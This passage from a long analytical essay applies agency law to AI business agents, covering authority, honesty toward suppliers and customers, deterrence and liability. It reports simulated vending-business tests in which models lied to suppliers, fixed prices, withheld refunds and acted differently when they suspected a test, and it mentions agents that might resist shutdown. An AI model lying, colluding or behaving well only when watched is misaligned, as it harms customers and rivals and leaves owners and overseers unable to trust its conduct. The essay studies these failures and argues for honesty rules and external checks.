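A wholesaler's ordering system could read the record before accepting an order, and the platform could update it as soon as the owner cancels the agent's authority. She would still have to write to her regular suppliers, who may no longer check the record. And if she mistypes a $500 limit as $5,000, a supplier who relies on the record has the kind of evidence against her that section 2.03 requires.

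Large commitments need the owner's confirmation, and the supplier has to know that. The shop's order form can state that an order above $500, or one lasting longer than a month, takes effect only when the owner confirms it through a link sent only to her. A supplier who has received that form can't reasonably believe that the agent alone could commit the shop to a year of deliveries totaling $5,760. But if the payment software pays for three unconfirmed orders of $800 because the account had the money, the supplier has good reason to think that the owner no longer requires confirmation.

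## What a loyal agent still owes to outsiders

An agent can cheat a supplier without exceeding its authority. Suppose the shop's agent falsely tells the wholesaler that a competitor has offered the standard item for $17. The wholesaler believes it and lowers its price from $20 to $18, which saves the owner $48 on an order of 24 items. The agent has kept to its spending limit and has lied for the owner's benefit, not its own. The duties of loyalty, care and reporting don't protect the wholesaler, because the agent owes them to the owner.

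### Lawful instructions and the agent's own wrongs

Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions. If the owner e-mails her manager to keep selling the item with the faulty battery and tell customers it has no known problems, he can refuse without breaching any duty to her. Riedl and Desai write that the principal's authority "never supersedes the law".

If the manager obeys her anyway, section 7.01 makes him personally liable to the customers he harms. The section covers torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud). Cheong and colleagues note that it applies even when the agent acts within his authority. The owner's e-mail is therefore no defense for him, although the customers may be able to sue her as well.

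A human manager therefore has both a right to refuse and a strong reason to use it. Liability doesn't deter software, so its restraint has to come from the design. (Who should pay for its wrongs is a separate question.)

### Keeping a secret and telling a lie

A shop manager represents the owner, so he doesn't have to help a customer get a good deal. He can start with a high price and say nothing about a cheaper shop across the road. He can also keep the owner's reserve price secret, and his duty of confidentiality normally requires him to. But he may not lie about a defect. A customer can decide whether an item is worth $30 to him without knowing the lowest price the shop would accept, but he can't see a defect inside a battery.

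American law doesn't require every seller to disclose every defect, and the rules vary by state. But a seller who knows of a hidden danger and says nothing takes a serious legal risk, and a half-truth such as "it passed its safety inspection" can mislead a customer as badly as a lie.

Lies about price fall somewhere in between. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to outsiders. Under the official comment, a client's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts, because negotiators expect some bluffing. But courts have been stricter about invented rival offers. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), Massachusetts's highest court held that a tenant could sue his landlord for allegedly lying about having an offer of $10,000 a year from someone else. The wholesaler in the example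 has much the same complaint about the $17 offer.

### A customer asks for the lowest price

Suppose the agent is allowed to sell the $30 item for as little as $27, and a customer asks for its lowest price. The agent could reveal the $27, refuse to say, or claim that $30 is the lowest.

The effect on profit depends on the customers. Suppose ten of them ask, six would pay $30 if they had to, and the other four would pay at most $28. Each item costs the shop $20.

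| The agent's answer | What the customers do | Profit over the cost of the goods |
|---|---|---|
| "$27" | All ten pay $27 | $70 |
| "I can't discuss that, but you're welcome to make an offer" | All ten offer $28, and the agent accepts | $80 |
| The same refusal | Six pay $30 and four offer $28 | $92 |
| "$30 is our lowest", and the agent holds to it | Six pay $30 and four leave | $60 |
| "$30 is our lowest", but the agent accepts $28 from anyone about to leave | Six pay $30 and four pay $28 | $92 |

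Revealing the $27 is honest but disloyal, unless the owner has agreed to it. It gives $3 to each customer who would have paid full price. The false answer is even worse for the shop if the agent sticks to it, because the shop loses four profitable sales.

The last row is less favorable to honest agents, because a lie can earn the owner $12 more if a refusal leads every customer to haggle. Four customers would then have a written message they know was false. Few of them could win a lawsuit over it, but they might post it online. An owner who cares only about this month's profit might accept that.

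Since honesty isn't always more profitable, a better argument for banning lies about a shop's lowest price is that one product may run thousands of shops. If its agents routinely tell such lies, customers will stop believing them, and a shop that really can't go below $30 will have no way to convince anyone. A model allowed to bluff would also have to judge, in each message, which lies the law tolerates, and so distinguish between statements as similar as a false "I can't go below $30" and a false "another customer has just offered me $30."

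If the pricing tool doesn't give the agent the reserve price, the agent can truthfully say that it doesn't know the lowest price the shop will accept. It shouldn't say "$30 is the lowest price I've been given." That would be true, but it would make the customer think the shop won't take less.

### Outsiders in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is stricter than the law on this point. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including through white lies or true statements chosen to mislead. Claude may still decline to share information, so it can keep the reserve price secret but can't falsely claim it is $30.

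The constitution also covers people whom Claude deals with but doesn't act for. It says Claude should treat their instructions as information, not orders, while still showing them decency and care where appropriate. Its professional standards include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

Agency law treats a wholesaler's requests the same way. The main difference is that a wholesaler who has been cheated can claim damages under tort law but has nothing to enforce under the constitution.

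The constitution protects a customer in the shop's chat window more than it protects the wholesaler, because the customer usually counts as a user. A business that builds on Claude may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Agency law has no such intermediate position.

### Simulated businesses

Anthropic's models have often fallen short of this standard in tests by Andon Labs, its partner in Project Vend. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers online, orders by e-mail and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

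Under its instructions, the model works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6 this AI just passed the vending machine test* quotes a blunter instruction from the prompt, to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance.

After being told to maximize profits, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It lied to customers about refunds, and Inc. reports that it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then withheld it. Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found only price-fixing, and less of it than before, but the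 next model, Claude Fable 5, lied to suppliers again.

Most of the results for the newer models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The balances are averages for models that ran a vending machine alone, and the price-fixing took place in the competitive games.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
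| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

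Models often misstate prices by accident, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard in one run. It was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

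TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six competitive games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference was about $108 a game. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty.

TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals. If the truces were agreements on prices, making them was a bigger legal problem than breaking them. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids competitors to fix prices, so a rival has no right to have such an agreement kept. Price-fixing harms the customers who pay $3 for water. Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the act, but later made similar proposals.

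In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm, and cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

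### What a simulation can show

A simulation gives each model the same business and records every message, so a tester can compare the soda price a model claimed with the price it paid. Few real suppliers could make that comparison. The tests also suggest that a model told to maximize profit doesn't need to lie, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying.

Andon's simulations can't show how often the shop's agent would lie to its wholesaler. Andon ran each of the newest models alone only six times. The prompt rewards only money, and failing to pay a refund has no consequences unless the simulation includes them, whereas a real customer can dispute a card payment or complain to a regulator. According to TechRepublic, models could report problems to the management, but always got the same automated reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon".

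A more basic difficulty is that the models may know the people in the tests aren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This kind of reasoning could make the tests overstate the danger, since a person who cheats at a board game doesn't necessarily cheat at work.

Suspicion can also distort results in other ways. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report from November, describes how the newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the benchmark's published paper. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and ranked 12th.

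An owner would take little comfort in knowing that a model misbehaves only when it thinks the people it is dealing with aren't real. Real and simulated complaints both reach the model as text, so it may guess wrong and ignore a refund that a real customer is waiting for. Good behavior in a test is also open to doubt, because a model may behave well only when it suspects that someone is checking.

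### Law-following AI and the henchman

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey both their principals and the law, and to refuse illegal orders. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and willing to break the law for him.

A crooked owner has to find a manager who will lie about the battery, and he might refuse, ask for more money or testify against her. If she can rent software that does whatever she wants, she no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Likewise, a government that wants to break the law needs many officials to go along with it, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) are most concerned with this case in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They want proof that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before governments give those agents power.

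There is some evidence that current models would help. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes assisting fraud among its case studies of frontier models in experimental scenarios. Training models to refuse also can't stop everyone because, as Riedl and Desai point out, a malicious user can get hold of a base model that hasn't had that training, though running it takes suitable hardware and technical skill. The shop owner is unlikely to go to that trouble, so a law-following product would probably restrain her better than it would restrain a criminal gang.

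One objection is that law is often too vague to follow mechanically. Two shops can usually match each other's posted prices legally, but agreeing to match them is illegal. It is less clear whether an agent breaks the law by writing to the shop next door, "These price cuts are hurting us both." An agent that refuses to do anything that might be illegal will be nearly useless. But if it settles every doubt in the owner's favor, it will help the owner do wrong and justify it in legal-sounding terms, much as Fable 5 did with "market stabilization".

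O'Keefe and colleagues reply that today's models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers no longer have to translate statutes into code. That removes a technical obstacle, but it doesn't settle questions on which competent lawyers disagree. Their proposal is more convincing where the law is clear, as it is about inventing a supplier's quotation. They concentrate on high-stakes uses and on requirements such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law.

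Disputed cases are harder because it is unclear who should decide them. Suppose a customer wants a refund for an item he dropped, and the owner says he isn't entitled to one, but the model interprets the law as entitling him to it. If the owner always decides, she can order the agent to ignore any law by denying that it applies. Letting the model decide would impose one developer's reading of consumer law on thousands of shops, though no court has approved that reading. A human manager who disagrees with the owner can refuse and leave the dispute to the courts.

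The closest equivalent for software is to refuse openly, as with the fireworks order. The software shouldn't also act against the owner. Lynch and colleagues count coaching whistleblowers as an alignment failure alongside assisting fraud, so a model can fail by enforcing the law too aggressively as well as by ignoring it.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that training can make an agent keep obeying the law. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops once supervision weakens. Models that recognize a vending machine test as a test strengthen that worry. This risk is a good reason to enforce the clearest rules with software outside the model, as with spending limits.

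### A requirement in two parts

The agent should advance the owner's interests within fixed rules of honesty and law that she can't waive. Its duty to her keeps it from revealing the $27, and the rules keep it from claiming that $30 is its lowest price. She must not be able to waive the rules because she will sometimes gain by breaking them, as she does in the negotiation when a lie earns her $12.

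The platform should publish the rules before she signs up, and she may add stricter ones. For the shop, they would include these:

- The agent makes no false statement about the goods, its lowest price or anyone else's offer. It may decline to answer.
- It doesn't sell an item with a known safety defect until the supplier or a regulator has cleared it, and it tells earlier buyers about the danger.
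- It doesn't discuss prices with competing shops or their agents.
- It pays every refund that the law or the shop's published policy requires, whatever that does to the month's profit.
- If the owner tells it to break a rule, it refuses, names the rule and carries on with the rest of its work.

Writing the rules into the agent's instructions should help. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark of AI managers in which an explicit instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. But instructions are not enough, since Fable 5 identified price-fixing as illegal without being reminded.

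Ordinary software can check several of the rules. The mail program can require a link to a stored quotation or invoice before it sends a message that mentions another supplier's price. This check would have stopped the claim about the $1.00 sodas, because the invoices showed $1.35. The mail program can also block messages to a list of competing shops, although a rival could write from a new address. The payment system can send undisputed refunds automatically, so that the model never weighs them against profit.

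A tester should play a dishonest owner as well as a pushy customer. As the owner, he can order the agent to tell buyers falsely that the battery is safe, then offer a business reason, a legal-sounding excuse and finally an assurance that it is only a simulation. The agent passes if it refuses each time, tells him why, and still won't reveal the reserve price to the next customer.

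## Legal personality, deterrence and who answers for the agent

An agent that passes every test may still go wrong in real business. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that the item with the faulty battery is safe to charge overnight, and the resulting fire does $20,000 of damage to his apartment. If a human manager had said this, the customer could sue the manager as well as the owner. He can't sue a program, and a program has no money to pay him, so someone else has to answer for what it said.

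### Why software is not an agent in law

In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), forthcoming in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, DeMott argues that an AI system is a tool, even if it can work without supervision. She calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither. Mik sets out the reasoning. Agency needs two persons who both consent to a continuing relationship, and an AI system is not a person and has no legal capacity. An agent must also have assets of its own, because it is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders.

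The Restatement leads to the same result. Section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, defines a person as an individual, an organization with legal capacity, a government, or any other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to that section, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument. But the comment describes the law "at present", and the last category would include anything to which a legislature grants legal capacity. Mik agrees that legal personality comes from a legislator's decision rather than from computing power.

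An agent doesn't need assets but must be able to owe a debt. A manager with an empty bank account is still an agent, because he can owe money he can't yet pay, and a court can take it from his later wages. Software can't owe a debt, no matter how much of the owner's money passes through its payment tool.

DeMott also warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". Between people, for example, "fiduciary" means among other things that a principal can recover a disloyal agent's secret profits without proving a loss. A platform could advertise a "fiduciary shopping agent" while its terms of service give the owner no such right. The warning applies to design work too. An engineer can use the duty of loyalty to decide what to test, but passing the test doesn't give the owner a legal claim when the product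 later fails.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favors applying agency law to AI and updating it step by step, arguing that nobody can design rules for such a general technology from scratch. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) addresses AI's lack of a mind. It points out that courts have long inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes, and sometimes invented it, so a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding what the system thinks. Both ideas might help a judge describe what happened to the customer with the burned apartment, but neither gives him a defendant who can pay. Gervais and Nay accept that AI systems are not legal persons.

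### What keeps a human agent honest

A principal can dismiss a disloyal agent, claim damages for her losses, and make him give up his profits and sometimes his pay. He may also lose a professional license or go to prison. Other employers may hear of his disloyalty and refuse to hire him. Kolt quotes Sitkoff's view that "the functional core of fiduciary obligation is deterrence", meaning that the agent behaves well because he expects to be penalized if he doesn't.

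Economists, following a 1968 article by Gary Becker on crime and punishment, express this as a comparison. Let G be what the agent gains by cheating, p the chance that someone catches him, and S everything he loses if they do. An agent who cares only about money stays honest if

p × S > G.

If a manager can gain $1,000 and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the sanction has to exceed $10,000 to deter him. Making him hand back the $1,000 isn't enough, since he would still come out $900 ahead on average. Dismissal may be enough. If he earns $4,000 a month and would need three months to find another job, he stands to lose $12,000. At a 10% chance of getting caught, that is an expected loss of $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 he would gain. A bad reference that doubles the time he needs to find a job also doubles the deterrent, which is one reason reputation matters so much in practice.

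Under this condition, detection must be more likely when an agent has less to lose. If the manager could gain $1,000 and lose only $4,000 in total, the chance of catching him would have to be above 25%. If he could lose only $500, even certain detection wouldn't deter him. An AI business agent has no wages, savings or career to lose, so S is zero and no level of detection would deter it. The software doesn't keep the gain either, so it has no reason of its own to weigh gain against loss.

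### Three ways to control an agent

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement work less well on AI agents than on people. The argument is strong for incentives, weaker for monitoring, and mixed for enforcement.

Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever someone programs them to maximize. A developer could program an agent to value its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, objects that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve.

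The vending machine simulations suggest he is right. Claude Opus 5, whose instructions said it would be judged on its bank balance, reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. A fine that reduced the balance might have changed its behavior, so deterrence may have some effect on a model with a financial goal. But such a model would weigh the expected fine against the gain from breaking the law. If it estimated the chance of detection at 10%, it would have a reason to tell a lie that gained it $1,000 whenever the fine was below $10,000.

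Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many AI failures come from a lack of competence. A bonus, for example, would not help an agent that missed a battery warning in the fourth paragraph of an e-mail.

Even human agents are hard to monitor, because a principal often hires an agent for skills she lacks and can't judge. Kolt expects monitoring to be harder with software that works faster than anyone can follow. He quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a "basic tautological challenge" in asking people to supervise systems built to outperform them. A second AI system could monitor the first, but it may have the same weaknesses, as the newsroom's supervising agent did.

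Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt's own proposals include real-time tracking and logs, which assume that monitoring is possible. Kolt does accept that AI agents can keep more detailed records than people, and that researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on a human. Desai and Riedl have the stronger argument for a shop with 40 sales a day, because software can compare every price with a limit. Kolt's doubts are more persuasive for decisions such as which products to stock, where a bad month might result from bad judgment or bad luck.

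Kolt also says that monitoring identifies problems but doesn't prevent them. That is generally true when a person reads reports, but less so when software does the monitoring, because a program that detects a forbidden payment can also hold it.

A principal's first means of enforcement is to end the relationship. Kolt warns that this may be costly if a business depends on the agent, and that some systems might resist a shutdown. Giving an agent a desire for personal freedom, so that the threat of losing it would deter the agent, could make resistance more likely. The shop's owner can easily end her agent's work by canceling its credentials.

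But dismissing an AI agent achieves less than dismissing a person. An owner who dismisses a careless manager can hire someone more careful. If she restarts the same model with the same instructions, the new agent will have the same tendencies, as will the agents in every other shop that uses the product.

### Whether AI agents are "ready"

Cheong and colleagues conclude that AI agents are "not ready to be Agents" in the legal sense. They give three reasons: several companies share control of an AI agent, it can't fulfill a legal agent's duties, and the threat of liability doesn't deter it.

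Their evidence on the duties is extensive. In one study they cite, reasoning models followed fewer than 25% of the instructions that applied to the reasoning itself. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, an agent started background processes with no condition for ending them. It correctly identified the risks when asked about them in the abstract, but did nothing about the processes it had already started.

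Such failures are good reasons not to leave software in sole charge of a shop, but they don't explain why it can't be an agent in law. A manager who forgets instructions and leaves machines running is a bad agent, and the owner can sue him because the law imposes an agent's duties on him whether or not he is reliable.

"Not ready" also suggests that waiting will help, and it probably will with some of the failures, such as the rule-breaking that Rabanser and colleagues found less often in newer models. But better training won't give a model savings or a reputation to lose, so even a perfectly reliable system would not meet DeMott's test. The accountability argument is therefore the most durable part of the thesis, and a reason to look for a responsible company or person rather than wait for a better model.

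### Prevention in place of deterrence

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Kolt quotes, compare fiduciary duties with the law on bank robbery. The state punishes robbers rather than searching everyone who enters a bank, because searches would cost too much and annoy honest customers. Fiduciary law likewise lets agents do their work and penalizes those who abuse their position.

A payment service needs only a fraction of a second to check each order an AI agent places, and the checks don't cause the resentment that close monitoring can cause in a human agent. This is the best argument for Desai and Riedl's proposal to replace the threat of penalties with technical limits.

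Developers also use something that resembles punishment. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical score for what it does, and a low score makes the same behavior less likely. Desai and Riedl warn against thinking of negative scores as pain. Deterrence works on someone who expects to be punished later, while this training changes the model before it starts the job.

Prevention can replace deterrence for acts that ordinary software can recognize, such as a $600 order or a $15 price. It works less well for a reassuring sentence about a battery, which a filter may not distinguish from honest advice. Prevention also doesn't compensate the customer after the fire. Damages serve that purpose as well as deterrence, so a company that has tried hard to prevent an accident may still owe the victim money.

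Somebody also has to pay for the controls. Desai and Riedl imagine "safe harbor" laws that would protect a company if rigorous tests showed that it had followed best practice. Such laws would give platforms a reason to test their products, but a fixed test can go out of date, and some models detect when they are being tested. If the company passed and the fire happened anyway, the customer might have to bear the $20,000 loss himself. A safe harbor that protected the company only from punitive damages, and left it liable for ordinary compensation, would be easier to defend.

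### Giving software a legal personality

One apparent solution is to make the software a legal person and give it money. Oliver discusses this possibility, and Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in a 2011 book that the law would eventually have to accept increasingly independent programs as legal persons.

Suppose a statute let the platform register the shop's agent as a legal person with $1,000 in its own account. The customer could sue the agent, win, and collect $1,000 of his $20,000. If the statute also protected the companies behind the agent, he would be worse off than before. Desai and Riedl fear this kind of liability shield. Legislators could require a larger fund or insurance, but they could equally require the platform to carry insurance without creating a new legal person.

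Rajagopalan (2026) argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. The abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), cites two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments called waqfs, and rivers. All have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the responsible position.

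The history is a good argument against treating companies as a precedent for AI personhood. When a court orders a company to stop selling a dangerous product, it relies on directors who know they may go to jail if they ignore the order. If a registered program had no directors, a court could name it in an order but would have nobody to carry the order out.

Rajagopalan separates cases in which one firm builds and deploys the agent from those in which the developer and deployer are different but known. The shop is the second kind of case. The customer can easily find the owner, the platform and the developer, but has difficulty deciding which of them is liable.

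### The owner as employer

If a human employee had caused the fire, the customer would probably sue the employer. Under section 2.04 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer".

The scope of employment can be surprisingly wide. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), which Cheong and colleagues cite, a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of its dry dock, and the ship slid off its supports. The government had to pay for the damage because sailors' drunkenness was a foreseeable risk of running a ship. Cheong and colleagues contrast this with drunkenness at work among truck drivers, which the law treats differently.

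Employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause within the scope of their jobs. The usual signs that an employee has left that scope are drunkenness, tiredness and personal motives. Software has none of these, which some see as a reason the rule fits AI badly, but it could make the rule simpler. The scope test spares employers from paying for their employees' private lives. An AI business agent has no private life, so a court might treat everything it does as within scope.

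The owner would then be liable for all the agent's torts, including those a stranger tricked it into committing. That would be simple but harsh on a small shop. The logic also has a gap, because an employer answers for a tort the employee committed, and a program with no legal duty to breach can't commit one. A court could fill the gap by asking whether a human who told the customer the same thing would have been negligent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, support that approach, arguing that people shouldn't get a "reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

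Making liability depend on control creates a different danger. A principal is usually liable for an employee, whose work she can direct in detail, but much less often for an independent contractor. Oliver warns that if courts applied this idea to software, operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". An owner who set a discount limit and wrote safety instructions would then be more likely to be held liable than one who gave the agent access to her bank account and didn't supervise it.

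Section 7.05 removes some of that incentive by making a principal liable for harm caused by her own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. She could therefore be liable for setting no limits. Kolt thinks a similar rule could cover the companies that design and deploy AI agents, but doubts whether its foreseeability requirement suits such unpredictable systems.

Errors by an AI agent may be easier to foresee than they seem. Nobody can predict which conversation will go wrong, but if an agent gives false safety advice in 1% of its 1,200 monthly conversations, its operator should expect about 12 cases a month. A company that has measured the error rate would struggle to call the next error unforeseeable. Companies could keep that defense by not measuring, so the law would also have to treat a failure to test as careless.

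Kolt sees another perverse incentive in the duty of care, which is stricter for specialists. If a product built for shops has to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same work, large developers may stick to general assistants and leave shops to smaller firms with less money for safety. Courts could avoid this by basing the standard on the work a company allows its product to do.

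### The software company as the legal agent

A lawsuit over hiring software suggests another possible defendant, the software's vendor. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

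Federal discrimination law makes this possible because its definitions of an employer include the employer's agents. On July 12, 2024, a federal court in California let the case continue. *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (Cooley, 2024) explains that the court held Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent if they had delegated hiring functions to it. On this theory, the agent is the company, which can consent to a relationship, owe duties and pay damages. The company uses the software to do the work, so the ruling is consistent with DeMott's position.

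Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) reports that the court has since conditionally certified a collective of applicants with age discrimination claims. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed part of the complaint but kept claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that these claims were connected enough to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated against Mobley, and lawyers at Duane Morris stress that the June decision wasn't a final ruling on the merits.

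If a court applied the same reasoning to the shop, the platform would take the place of the missing manager. It would owe the owner loyalty and care, and the customer could sue it for its own wrongs under section 7.01. But *Mobley* is a weak basis for that argument because it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, where the test is what work the employer delegated. Common-law agency also requires the owner to have the right to control the platform, and a small shop that pays $100 a month for a standard product can hardly tell the platform how to operate.

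### Who pays under the contract

The contract between the owner and the platform usually determines how they divide liability. Frankfurt Kurnit lists contractual allocation, agency law and product liability as frameworks that American courts will probably use for AI agents. Desai and Riedl cite the legal scholar Derek Bambauer, who notes that software vendors, unlike most product sellers, can "disclaim all liability."

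Suppose the platform serves 200 shops at $100 a month, and its terms limit what it owes each shop to 12 months' fees, or $1,200. In any year, each shop has a 1% chance of a fire like the customer's. The platform could prevent these fires by spending $50,000 on a filter that searches suppliers' mail for safety warnings and blocks sales of any item they name.

| | Expected yearly cost of fires | Time for the filter to pay for itself |
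|---|---|---|
| One owner, acting alone | $200 | 250 years |
| The platform, if it bears the full loss | $40,000 | 15 months |
| The platform, with its liability capped | $2,400 | More than 20 years |

The filter is worth building, and only the platform can build it at a sensible cost per shop. The cap removes most of its financial reason to do so, because the owners and their customers bear nearly all the losses. Kolt's suggested test would assign liability more usefully, based on which company or person could have prevented the harm, given their information and power to change the system, and which has the resources to put it right. In this example, both criteria favor holding the platform liable rather than the owner, though a fault in the model's training might be a reason to hold the developer liable.

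The cap doesn't bind the customer, who never agreed to it. He can try to sue the platform or the developer directly, perhaps by claiming that the software is a defective product. Desai and Riedl think product liability may be the better way to understand harm to outsiders, but they aren't sure how well it will work for software. The owner is less likely to recover her own losses this way. If the agent sells stock too cheaply, she loses money without any injury or property damage, and American courts usually let the contract govern such losses.

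### New laws on liability

Cheong and colleagues want statutes to divide responsibility among the companies involved, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does among advisers, brokers and custodians. To make claims easier to prove, they also suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, and rules that presume fault or shift the burden of proof when the defendant holds the evidence. Without internal logs, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful answer came from careless testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a reasonable compromise between two dangers.

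The European Union has gone furthest in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which Cheong and colleagues give as an example. The directive combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who lack information. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury and damage to their private property, so a shop owner who lost her profit margin would get nothing under it.

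California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to the website Humanoid Liability, Governor Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It rules out an argument like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because defendants can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

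Two federal bills would do more. Senators introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, on September 29, 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the bill has sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", so it could help the shop's owner as well as her customers. It also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might apply to contract terms like the $1,200 cap.

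The Regulatory Review reports that Senator Warner's consumer bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require that the user's authorization be limited in scope and revocable, and that agents keep records. According to the summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), users could also switch agents freely and keep their access to certain online platforms. That would make dismissal a more serious threat to the company behind the agent, because the company cares about losing customers.

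The bill is less helpful after an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for unauthorized or mistaken conduct among its open questions. For example, if a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a much more expensive room than she expected, someone still has to decide who pays the difference.

Until such laws pass, the owner must settle these matters in her contract with the platform. She should ask for a liability cap that reflects the harm the agent could do, insurance that covers claims by her customers, and access to the logs if someone sues her. The contract should also name a person at the platform who can stop the agent and must answer her questions. While she is away, someone she trusts needs authority to call that person, because a customer who reports a fire on Saturday can't wait for her to come home.
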